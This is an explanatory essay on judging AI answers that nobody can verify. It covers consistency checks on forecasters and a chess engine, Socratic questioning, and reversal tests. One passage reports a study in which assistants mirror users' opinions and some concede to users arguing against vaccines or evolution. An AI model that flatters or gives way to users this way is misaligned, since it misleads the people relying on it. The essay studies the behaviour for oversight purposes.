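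The answer format matters too, because two models that each pick at random among the three wrong options of a GPQA question will match a third of the time. Ding allowed for this, and for each model's preferred answer positions, by calculating how often the wrong answers would match by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong (71%), against 38% expected by chance. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, against 27% expected by chance, but 12 questions are too few to rule out coincidence. Open mathematical answers offer many more ways to be wrong, so 53% on MATH is striking. But that figure can't come from many problems, because the researchers used 128 and the models' most common answers were wrong on only 4 to 26% of them.

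Someone comparing two models' answers needs a rate like the one Tan and colleagues measured, because the second model may be right when the first is wrong, and the comparison then exposes the error. In the imaginary case, the second model gives the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If it gives the same answer on 85% of those the first gets right, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.20, or about 4, and raises a 60% belief that the answer is correct to 86%. Using the 50% rate by mistake would give a ratio of only 1.7 and make the second model look much less useful. Using the 9.6% rate would make it look too useful, because that rate counts only errors that the second model also repeats consistently, and a user who asks once will see more matching errors than that.

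The homeowner would therefore do better to ask one model from another company than to ask the first model ten more times. She should ask it an open question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer. Before relying on a match, she should check the reasons both models give. If both cite the rule that walls parallel to the joists carry no load, they probably learned it from the same kind of home-improvement advice, and their agreement mostly shows how common the rule is. The original drawings of her house would be a better second source than another model.

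## What can logical consistency checks prove when nobody knows the answer?

Contradictory answers to different questions can expose an error even if nobody knows how often the model repeats its wrong answers. The homeowner's model gave her one answer that her wall carries no load and another that the joists rest on it. These can't both be true, so she could tell without an engineer that at least one was wrong.

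But she couldn't tell which answer was wrong. And if the model had said that the joists pass over the wall and rest on the outer walls, the two answers would have been consistent, but both could still have been false. This could happen if the model mistook her house for a more common design and described that design correctly. So a consistency check can prove that there is an error, by finding a contradiction, but it can't prove that the answers are right.

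### The general form of a check

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general form for such checks. Each check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q that must hold between their true answers, whatever those answers are. If Q doesn't hold between the model's answers, at least one of them is wrong.

In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving can't be lower than its chance of winning. If the model gives Argentina a 40% chance of surviving, we know before the tournament starts that it has made a mistake.

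The proof works only if P holds, so a paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can cause a false alarm. Each question should also go in its own conversation, rather than all in one as in a Socratic dialogue.

A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent would require ruling out violations in every possible set of related questions, which is rarely feasible. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violations "does not mean an absence of bugs".

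### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, so people can't tell whether its rating of a single position is correct. Ratings run from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so even a beginner can see that the rating should stay the same.

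Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's rating of each one with its ratings of rotated and mirrored versions. The ratings differed by more than 0.25, an eighth of the whole scale, in about 1,200 positions (0.6%).

Positions without pawns are rare in serious games. The researchers also swapped the two sides' pieces in 400,000 positions from real games, and the rating changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01% of them. But a rare error can still decide a game. In one master-level position, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

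Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The number of failures found also depends on how hard the testers look. When the engine searched fairly deeply, 0.4% of random positions had ratings that differed by more than 0.25. When the researchers used a program to evolve positions whose ratings differed as much as possible, the share rose to 0.9 to 1.2%.

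The people who found the engine's contradictions proved that some of its ratings were wrong, but not that they themselves were better at chess. They would have been foolish to replace its ratings with their own.

### Early tests on forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now long out of date, on forecasts about events years away. They checked four rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, rewording must not change a forecast, some quantities can only move one way over time (the 100-metre world record can't get slower), and conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, p(A given B) × p(B) = p(B given A) × p(A). These are the percentages of cases with what they call strong violations:

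| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| Rewording | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| One-way trends | 42% | 16% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% | 69% |

The last column shows that a prompt can greatly improve consistency on one rule without helping on the others. The figures for Bayes' rule are high partly because its threshold was stricter. For negation, the total had to miss 1 by more than 0.2 to count as a violation. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 was enough.

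In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Lawyers may disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks an extra felony should improve a suspect's chances. Consistency checks are useful on disputed questions like this because people only have to agree on the rule being tested.

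The model was more consistent on bail than on forecasts, probably because each suspect was described by only a few facts and a simple rule could cover them all. The researchers point out that consistent decisions need not be legally correct, and a model that refused bail to everybody would pass this test perfectly.

### Ten rules for forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules. Here p(A) is the forecast for event A:

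| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A in other words) |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B |
| And | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 |
| Or | p(A or B) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most p(A) + p(B) |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) |
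| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) |
| Double conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) |

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election, and a 50% chance of raising taxes if it wins. The conditional rule requires the forecaster to give a 30% chance that the party does both.

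Forecasts vary a little between runs, so hardly any will satisfy these rules exactly. To tell small violations from large ones, the researchers used a common scale taken from betting. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), an opponent can choose bets that guarantee a loss for anyone whose probabilities break the rules.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who replaces the forecasts with her own. On each question, she earns the natural logarithm of her probability for the actual outcome, minus the natural logarithm of the forecaster's probability for it. They measure the violation by the largest total profit she can guarantee. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, this profit is −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

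Take a forecaster that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader's best choice is about 0.45 for the event and 0.55 for the negation:

| The trader's profit | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| On the event | −0.106 | +0.096 |
| On its negation | +0.117 | −0.086 |
| Total | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The researchers set their threshold at 0.01, so this pair only just fails. If a forecaster gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, the sum also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the violation is about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. A forecaster that gives the event 0.1 and its negation 0.9 has a violation of zero, even if the event is almost certain to happen.

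### Do more consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

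Forecasters that broke the conditional rule more badly tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. No other rule had a correlation of 0.9 or more on either set; the double conditional rule had correlations of 0.78 and 0.75. The negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke it more were, if anything, more accurate. The correlations for the "or" rule were 0.14 and −0.24.

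A high correlation between consistency and accuracy is useful for long-range forecasts, because consistency violations can be measured today, while the outcomes may be years away. But this correlation is based on few forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both. Like the correlation in the study of rewording by Lunardi and colleagues, it compares whole forecasters, so it doesn't show whether a particular forecast is right.

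### Forcing forecasts to agree

If contradictions go with errors, removing the contradictions might remove some of the errors. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program writes related questions, gets a forecast for each from a base model, and returns the forecast that the trader would choose for the original question. It can repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds:

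| Rule enforced | Failures of that rule, before and after | Failures of the conditional rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule removed most violations of that rule, but it made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. The other two rules brought modest gains. Enforcing negation and paraphrase together gave a Brier score of 0.202, worse than enforcing no rules. The researchers concluded that the method did not reliably improve either accuracy or consistency on the rules it wasn't enforcing.

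The trader is certain to make a profit, which means that her forecasts are certain to be better in total, across the original question and the related ones. In the example above, if the event happens, her forecast for it (0.45) is worse than the original forecast (0.5), and her whole profit comes from the negation. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the forecast that the user sees.

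Making forecasts satisfy one rule can also make them violate another. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to A, 0.5 to B given A, and 0.3 to A and B together, which satisfies the conditional rule, but also gives 0.6 to "not A". Enforcing the negation rule moves A to 0.5. If the other two forecasts already agree with their negations, they don't change, and the conditional rule now fails because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.3.

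The gain from paraphrases may have little to do with logic. For two paraphrases, the trader's forecast is just an average of the original forecasts, taken in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Averaging forecasts often removes some of their random error, even when consistency isn't the goal.

*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a better result from applying the rules inside the model. Imposing them on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text, produced probabilities that were coherent and more accurate than the ones the models wrote out. This suggests that the models held some information that was missing from their written answers, but a user who sees only those answers can't recover it this way.

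### What newer models changed

Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested the consistency of GPT-5.1's forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). GPT-5.1 could search the web for news before each forecast. Another model wrote questions related to each of 1,587 test questions, including its negation. The probabilities GPT-5.1 gave for an event and its negation should have added up to 1, but their sum was still off by about 0.22 (root mean square). One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 searched separately for each question and may have found different articles.

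The researchers compared several ways to reconcile the forecasts. Projection makes the smallest overall change that satisfies every rule. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on questions with known outcomes to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for all the related questions. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised inconsistency. Negative numbers are improvements:

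| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that require a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

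The two methods that removed every contradiction barely improved accuracy or reduced it. The trained model was just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency (the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% is well within what chance could produce). It did almost as well (−8.9%) when it read ten forecasts of the same question and no related questions. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the reasoning.

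Yuan and colleagues illustrate why the reasoning matters with the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the correct first forecast wrong. The two numbers don't show which case applies, but the reasons behind them might, for example if one forecast relies on an old poll.

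Models had already improved a lot on simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them: an outcome that follows from another can't be less likely than the other, and the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. But consistency within each model doesn't guarantee consistency between models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) took forecasts for the different outcomes of one question from different models. When three models each forecast one of the three possible outcomes for the number of international health emergencies declared in 2026, they gave 16%, 44% and 11%. These add up to 71% rather than 100%, so at least one forecast must be too low, though each model might have been consistent if asked about all three outcomes.

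*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models a harder test based on the expected-evidence rule. In one puzzle, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model receives information on each paper's past accuracy. In separate conversations, Potash asks for the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one of the papers is careful, the chance of closure if that paper is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. They satisfy the rule because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

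The models' probabilities for a full set of alternatives nearly always added up to 1, but a model's direct answer often differed from the one calculated from its answers about the parts. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap on the log-odds scale, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Some of the inconsistency came from wording and would shrink if a user averaged over several phrasings, but part of it persisted across phrasings in four of the seven models.

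Because the puzzles have known answers, Potash could test whether a model's inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong than its consistent ones. The correlations across forecasters couldn't show this. In every model, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with large gaps had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with small gaps, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two large gaps and Claude Opus 5.5 only four. Part of the relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

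A gap is therefore a useful warning, but the user still has to find out which answer to distrust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, the assembled answer was closer to the truth than the direct one 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was closer only 28% of the time. Even when the gap was small, direct answers missed the truth by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, depending on the model, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

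### A forecaster that knows nothing

A program that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes seven of the ten consistency checks used by Paleka and colleagues. It passes the negation check because its answers to a question and its negation add up to 100%, and the paraphrase check because its answer never changes. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes the expected-evidence check. It fails only "but", the conditional and the double conditional. The conditional check, for example, would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.

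The three checks that this program fails were also the three whose violations correlated best with Brier scores on the news questions. This could be a coincidence, and the pattern was weaker on the website questions. But it makes sense if poor forecasters often stay close to 50%, since doing so helps them pass the other seven checks without knowing anything.

Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. That is probably true, but a consistent picture doesn't have to contain any information. A program could treat every simple question as a separate coin toss, answering 50% to A, 50% to B given A, 25% to "A and B" and 75% to "A or B". It would pass all ten checks as long as the events are logically unrelated. Its Brier score on simple questions would be 0.25, which is worse than the 0.152 GPT-5.1 scored in the study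 by Yuan and colleagues despite contradicting itself.

Requiring bolder forecasts wouldn't help either. Someone who believed every word of a forged history of the next ten years would answer 0% or 100% to every question it covered. If the forgery didn't contradict itself, these forecasts would also pass all ten checks, no matter how few of its events happened.

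## What does a Socratic dialogue establish when no authority can settle the question?

Consistency rules for forecasts compare answers from separate conversations, whereas Socrates, in Plato's dialogues, looks for contradictions within a single conversation and bases each question on the last answer. In this method, which scholars call the elenchus, he shows that a person's own admissions contradict what that person claimed. He mostly used it on moral questions, for which he had no answer key, and he denied knowing the answers himself. A user who can't check a model's claim may try something similar by asking the model to agree to one small step at a time. It isn't obvious what the steps add, although a chain of agreed steps feels more solid than a bare verdict.

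### How Socrates refutes Polus

In Plato's *Gorgias*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1925, Socrates asks Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, whether it is worse to do wrong or to suffer it. Socrates says he has no use for the votes of the many. He needs one witness, Polus himself. Polus makes one claim and then grants three more:

| | What Polus accepts |
|---|---|
| p, his claim | Suffering wrong is worse than doing it |
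| q | Doing wrong is fouler (more shameful) than suffering it |
| r | If one thing is fouler than another, it exceeds the other in pain, in evil or in both |
| s | Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it |

Together, q and r imply that doing wrong exceeds suffering wrong in pain, in evil or in both. By s, doing wrong isn't more painful, so it must exceed suffering wrong in evil. Doing wrong is therefore worse, which contradicts p. When Socrates asks whether anyone would then prefer to do wrong, Plato has Polus reply, "I think not, by this argument at least."

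Polus was right to be wary, because r is weaker than it looks. Socrates introduced it with beautiful bodies, which are useful for something or give pleasure to onlookers. When he turned to wrongdoing, he compared the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's and no longer mentioned onlookers. If doing wrong is fouler because it is painful to watch, s doesn't rule that out and nothing follows about evil. Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of ancient philosophy, made this objection in 1967. Polus had agreed to every step even though the argument had this gap.

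### Vlastos's problem

In 1983 Vlastos raised a more general problem. Even if r were repaired, the argument would show only that p, q, r and s cannot all be true, not which of them is false. Polus could keep p and give up q, which Callicles, the next speaker, thinks he should have done. Callicles complains that Polus was ashamed to say what he really thought, and so went along with the conventional view that doing wrong is fouler.

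Socrates nevertheless tells Polus that the view Socrates defended has turned out to be true. Vlastos found two assumptions that would entitle Socrates to say so. The first, which Potter quotes in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, is that anyone with a false moral belief always has true beliefs that entail its negation. The second is that Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent. Socrates' evidence for this was that years of argument had not exposed a contradiction in them.

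Together, these assumptions imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, he would also hold true beliefs that entail its negation, and his beliefs would be inconsistent. Since Socrates accepts the admissions he gets from Polus, those are true too, so p must be the false one.

Nearly all of the argument depends on the assumption about false beliefs, which implies that nobody can hold a consistent set of moral beliefs if some of them are false. Potter compares this to the usual difficulty for coherence theories of truth, which is that a set of beliefs can apparently be consistent and partly false. The believer in a forged history of the next ten years has such a set of beliefs about the future, and it is hard to see why moral beliefs should be different. Donald Davidson discussed Vlastos's paper in *Plato's Philosopher*, in the London Review of Books. He agreed that,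 as a matter of logic, the elenchus only demonstrates that some propositions are inconsistent, but he also thought that Plato eventually regained confidence in it as a way to reach the truth through consistency.

### Benson's reply

Hugh Benson thinks Socrates never needed these assumptions, because Socrates claimed only to expose inconsistency. Benson argues in *Socratic Method* (2009) that refuting p requires premises more credible than p. Socrates requires only that the answerer believes each premise and recognises that he believes it. But the answerer also believes p, so Socrates has no grounds for considering the premises more credible than p.

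A numerical example illustrates Benson's point. Suppose p has a 60% chance of being true, q, r and s have a 95% chance each, and these chances are independent. If we then learn that the four cannot all be true, the chance that p is true drops to about 18%. If all four start at 60%, it drops only to 54%. The contradiction is the same in both cases, but it greatly lowers the chance that p is true only if the other claims are more credible to begin with.

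On Benson's reading, Socrates can still conclude that the answerer lacks knowledge, because he thinks knowing a subject requires coherent beliefs about it. Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates in these dialogues, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to admit their ignorance. A test that everyone fails may well show that nobody is wise, but it doesn't help us decide whom to consult.

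An overseer usually has to consult someone. The chess engine that contradicted itself would fail Socrates' standard and still be the best adviser available.

Scholars have not settled the dispute between Vlastos and Benson. *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds Vlastos persuasive and describes Socrates as having grounds to keep his beliefs that are well tested and have never been refuted. Most scholarship since the 1980s has tried to solve or dissolve the problem, according to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020). Others doubt that the problem matters so much. *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an essay by Harold Tarrant that uses word counts to show how rarely Plato uses the term "elenchos".

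Surviving many tests supports a belief only if the tests are independent, and the same is true of agreement among witnesses. If each conversation has an independent 50% chance of exposing a false belief, only about one false belief in a thousand will survive ten conversations. But nearly everyone Socrates talked to took slavery for granted, so a mistaken belief about slavery could have survived any number of conversations with them.

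### An answerer who wants to please

Socrates insists that people say what they believe, because the premises come from the answerer. In Plato's *Gorgias* he tells Callicles that any view they both agree on must be true, because Callicles has knowledge, goodwill and frankness. He found other people too ignorant to test him, too indifferent to tell him the truth, or too bashful to speak frankly.

An answerer is more likely to object to a false step if he has the knowledge to notice the error and the frankness and goodwill to mention it.

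Callicles soon shows what happens when these conditions fail. Asked whether pleasure and the good are the same, he says they are, to avoid contradicting what he said before. Socrates objects that someone who speaks against his own convictions is no longer a fit partner in the search for truth. Later, after Socrates has refuted him, Callicles says that Socrates seizes on concessions people make in jest. He then agrees to a further step to finish the argument and please Gorgias, who is listening. Eventually Socrates has to continue without him, and he invites the others to interrupt if they think the admissions he makes to himself are untrue.

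A chat model can give both kinds of empty answer, by sticking to its earlier replies or agreeing with whoever is asking. So its consistency over a long conversation may have as little to do with the subject as Callicles' answer about pleasure did.

The overseer needs to know whether the model would give the same answer without being led to it, but she doesn't need to settle whether it believes anything. She can turn each admission into a neutral question, ask it in a new conversation, and see whether the model gives the same answer. Socrates required less of people. Benson points out that Charmides, a young man whom Socrates questions about temperance, ends up offering a definition he has heard from others and perhaps doesn't understand, and Socrates examines it anyway.

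### The doubled square

Plato's *Meno* contains a dialogue of the same form that does reach a firm conclusion. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, to find the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says the side should be twice as long. Socrates asks whether he still thinks so, and he does. They draw the larger square and find it covers sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and says he doesn't know the answer.

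Socrates remarks that the boy would earlier have given his first answer "before any number of people any number of times". The answer was self-consistent but wrong, and asking again didn't change it. The boy gave it up only when the drawing showed a square of the wrong size.

Socrates then puts four of the two-foot squares together to make one large square. He draws a diagonal across each small square, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square in half, so the tilted square is made of four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet in total. Its side is about 2.83 feet, a length that no fraction can express exactly, so Socrates was sensible to let the boy point to the line if he preferred not to calculate it.

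The boy says yes to nearly all of this, but his agreement doesn't support the conclusion. He had agreed just as readily to the wrong answer, and Socrates thought of the diagonals. If the boy had denied that a diagonal cuts a square in half, we would conclude that he hadn't understood the question. The tilted square would still cover eight square feet, which anyone can confirm by working through the proof without him.

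Plato also used the boy's answers to argue that the boy was recollecting knowledge his soul already had, so it mattered that the opinions were the boy's own. This makes the answers evidence about the boy, but the evidence about the square is still the drawing. Even after these answers, Plato has Socrates say that the boy has only true opinions, which feel like a dream, and will need to be asked the same questions many times and in many forms before he knows. Rewording the questions teaches the boy, because each new form gives him another chance to see why the answer is right.

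No drawing can show that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, so Polus's argument depends on people agreeing to that step. The homeowner's question about her wall is difficult for a different reason. The answer depends on how her house was built, and that information may not be in the model's training data or her prompt. Questioning can help someone work out geometry from a drawing in the sand, but it can't supply a model with a fact it has no access to.

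### Ten yeses in a row

Suppose the homeowner leads the model through ten steps, from how joists work to the conclusion that her wall isn't load-bearing, and each step has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance of being right, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%.

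The errors may not be independent. If all ten steps depend on the same picture of her house, they could be right or wrong together, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 95%. The verdict might also be true even if a step is false. Checking the steps herself helps a great deal. If she confirms seven, the other three are all right about 86% of the time.

Leading questions cause a further problem because the questioner chooses the claims the model is asked to accept. If the model answers yes to 98% of true steps and 60% of false ones, and an unsound ten-step chain contains exactly one false step, the model accepts every step in 82% of sound chains and 50% of unsound ones. Agreement with all ten steps then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises a 60% belief that the chain is sound to 71%. A yes to the doubtful step alone would have the same ratio, since the other nine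 steps are true in both cases and cancel out.

She would do better to put each step to the model as an open question in a separate conversation. Suppose it then confirms 90% of true steps and only 10% of false ones. Confirmation of all ten steps is then nine times as likely if the chain is sound as if it has one false step, so it raises her belief from 60% to 93%. But only 35% of sound chains would pass, so one failure isn't a good reason to discard the chain, though it shows her which step to examine.

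### Leading the model the other way

A reversal test is an easier way to check a series of yes answers from the model. The user opens a new conversation and leads the model just as carefully towards the opposite conclusion. This is like the homeowner's earlier trick of claiming the opposite, except that the user argues for it instead of just stating it.

In her first conversation, she might get the model to agree that joists rest on walls that cross them, that her wall runs alongside them, and that it therefore supports no joists and carries nothing. In the second, the model might agree that the weight of an upstairs wall has to reach the ground, that builders often put one wall above another, that a bedroom wall stands roughly above hers, and that her wall is therefore probably carrying weight.

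If the model accepts both conclusions, its agreement with the first chain was very weak evidence for that chain's conclusion. But by comparing the two conversations, she learns something a verdict could not have told her, which is that either the admissions in them cannot all be true or one of the steps doesn't follow. She has carried out an elenchus by using the model's two sets of answers against each other. When she reads the conversations side by side, she can see that the first chain moved from "no joist rests on it" to "it carries nothing", much as Socrates' argument moved from the onlooker's pain to the wrongdoer's.

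If the model accepts one conclusion and resists the other, it was probably doing more than following the questioner. It could still be repeating a popular misconception. Her second argument may also have been weaker than her first, since people usually know the case for their own side better. She can ask a different model to write both arguments, keep them to the same length and tone, and repeat the test a few times.

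The test works on moral and political questions too.

### Arguing with assistants about 38 disputed topics

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports a large version of the reversal test, with 13 assistants. Two of them were made by Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company where most of the researchers work. The 38 topics, all in Brazilian Portuguese, range from abortion and pension reform to free will, and include six with a scientific consensus, such as evolution.

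Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided, in conversations of five turns each. In the direct version, the user kept pressing the assistant for its opinion. In the debate version, the user never asked for one. The agreeing and disagreeing users argued for their side with growing force, while the undecided user explored both sides. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then judged whether the assistant's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

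An assistant counted as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the user who agreed and disagreeing with the user who disagreed. These are the percentages of topics on which that happened:

| Assistant | Asked for its opinion | In a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 |
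| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0 | 78.9 |

According to the paper's summary, debate produces two to three times as much mirroring, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. That is still a large increase, and it is much larger for some assistants. When a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for its opinion, its answer often didn't simply follow the user's view, but when the user argued with it, it came to agree on most topics, whichever side the user took.

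Some of the mirroring occurred on questions with an accepted answer. When asked for their opinions, nearly all the larger assistants kept to the scientific consensus on the shape of the Earth, homeopathy and climate change. But in debates, some of them conceded to users who argued against vaccines or evolution.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored least, but on about a fifth of topics in debate it argued against whichever side the user took. A reply that always opposes the user is as uninformative as one that always agrees, so a low mirroring score doesn't prove that an assistant has a view of its own. A better test is how often its verdict stays the same with all three users, or with two of them while it remains neutral or refuses with the third. In debates this happened on about 60% of topics for Haiku and Kimi K2, and on 3% for Llama 4 Maverick.

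In a further experiment, the researchers took 200 cases in which an assistant had taken a side while debating an undecided user. A new user then argued for the other side. With Opus 4.6 as the user, 71% of the assistants' positions flipped. With the weaker models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, about 59% did. The result of a reversal test therefore depends on which model plays the user, and an assistant that resists a clumsy user may give way to a skilled one. Better arguments should change more positions, but Opus argued for whichever side the assistant had rejected, so the quality of its arguments did not indicate which side was right.

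Chance accounts for some of these changes, but it can hardly explain a flip rate of 71%. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdicts differed in only 21% of cases, even counting changes to or from neutral. That is still often enough that an overseer should not conclude much from a single pair of conversations about one topic.

I am less sure what the debate verdicts mean. The user never asked for an opinion, so the judge had to infer one from how the assistant handled the arguments. An assistant that calls a point strong may only be acknowledging it, as a good teacher would. In the direct version, which doesn't have this problem, the median assistant still mirrored the user on half of the topics.

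### When one model questions another

In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues had one language model cross-examine another about a factual claim the second had made. The examiner asked questions over several turns, followed up on the answers, and then decided whether the claim was correct. On four sets of factual questions, cross-examination found errors better than the simpler methods they compared it with, often by a wide margin. The models are long out of date, so the result mainly matters as a demonstration that questioning can work.

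Cohen and colleagues relied on the idea that a false claim will probably conflict with other things the model says. This is a weaker version of the assumption Vlastos attributed to Socrates, that anyone with a false moral belief also has true ones that contradict it. Cross-examination only requires conflicts to be more common with false claims than with true ones, and researchers can measure how common they are on questions with an answer key. In Potash's puzzles, larger gaps between a model's answers went with larger errors, which gives the idea some newer support. But cross-examination will probably miss a misconception that the examiner shares.

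The examiner can also cause contradictions. If it presses hard, the other model may abandon a correct claim, as many models did under pushback, and the examiner will record an inconsistency. A fair examiner should therefore ask for further facts without expressing disbelief.

Akbir Khan and colleagues later tested debate between two models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They gave both models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. Nogueira and colleagues cite this study as a complement to their own, in which the assistant was the party under pressure and heard from only one side at a time. Khan's judges heard both sides together,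 so a single conversation contained both halves of a reversal test.

Khan's debaters could also quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. These quotations partly served the same purpose as the drawing in the *Meno*, because a judge could rely on them without trusting either debater. A debate about whether justice requires a wealth tax would have few quotations that a judge could rely on in this way.

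### Reflective equilibrium

If there is no drawing to check for moral questions, consistency may be the best evidence we can get. The strongest case for this comes from reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He adapted it from Nelson Goodman, who had argued in the 1950s that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them and the inferences we accept to fit each other.

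A person who follows the method starts with her considered judgements about particular cases. Rawls leaves out judgements she makes with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgements. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less credible and continues until her principles and judgements are consistent.

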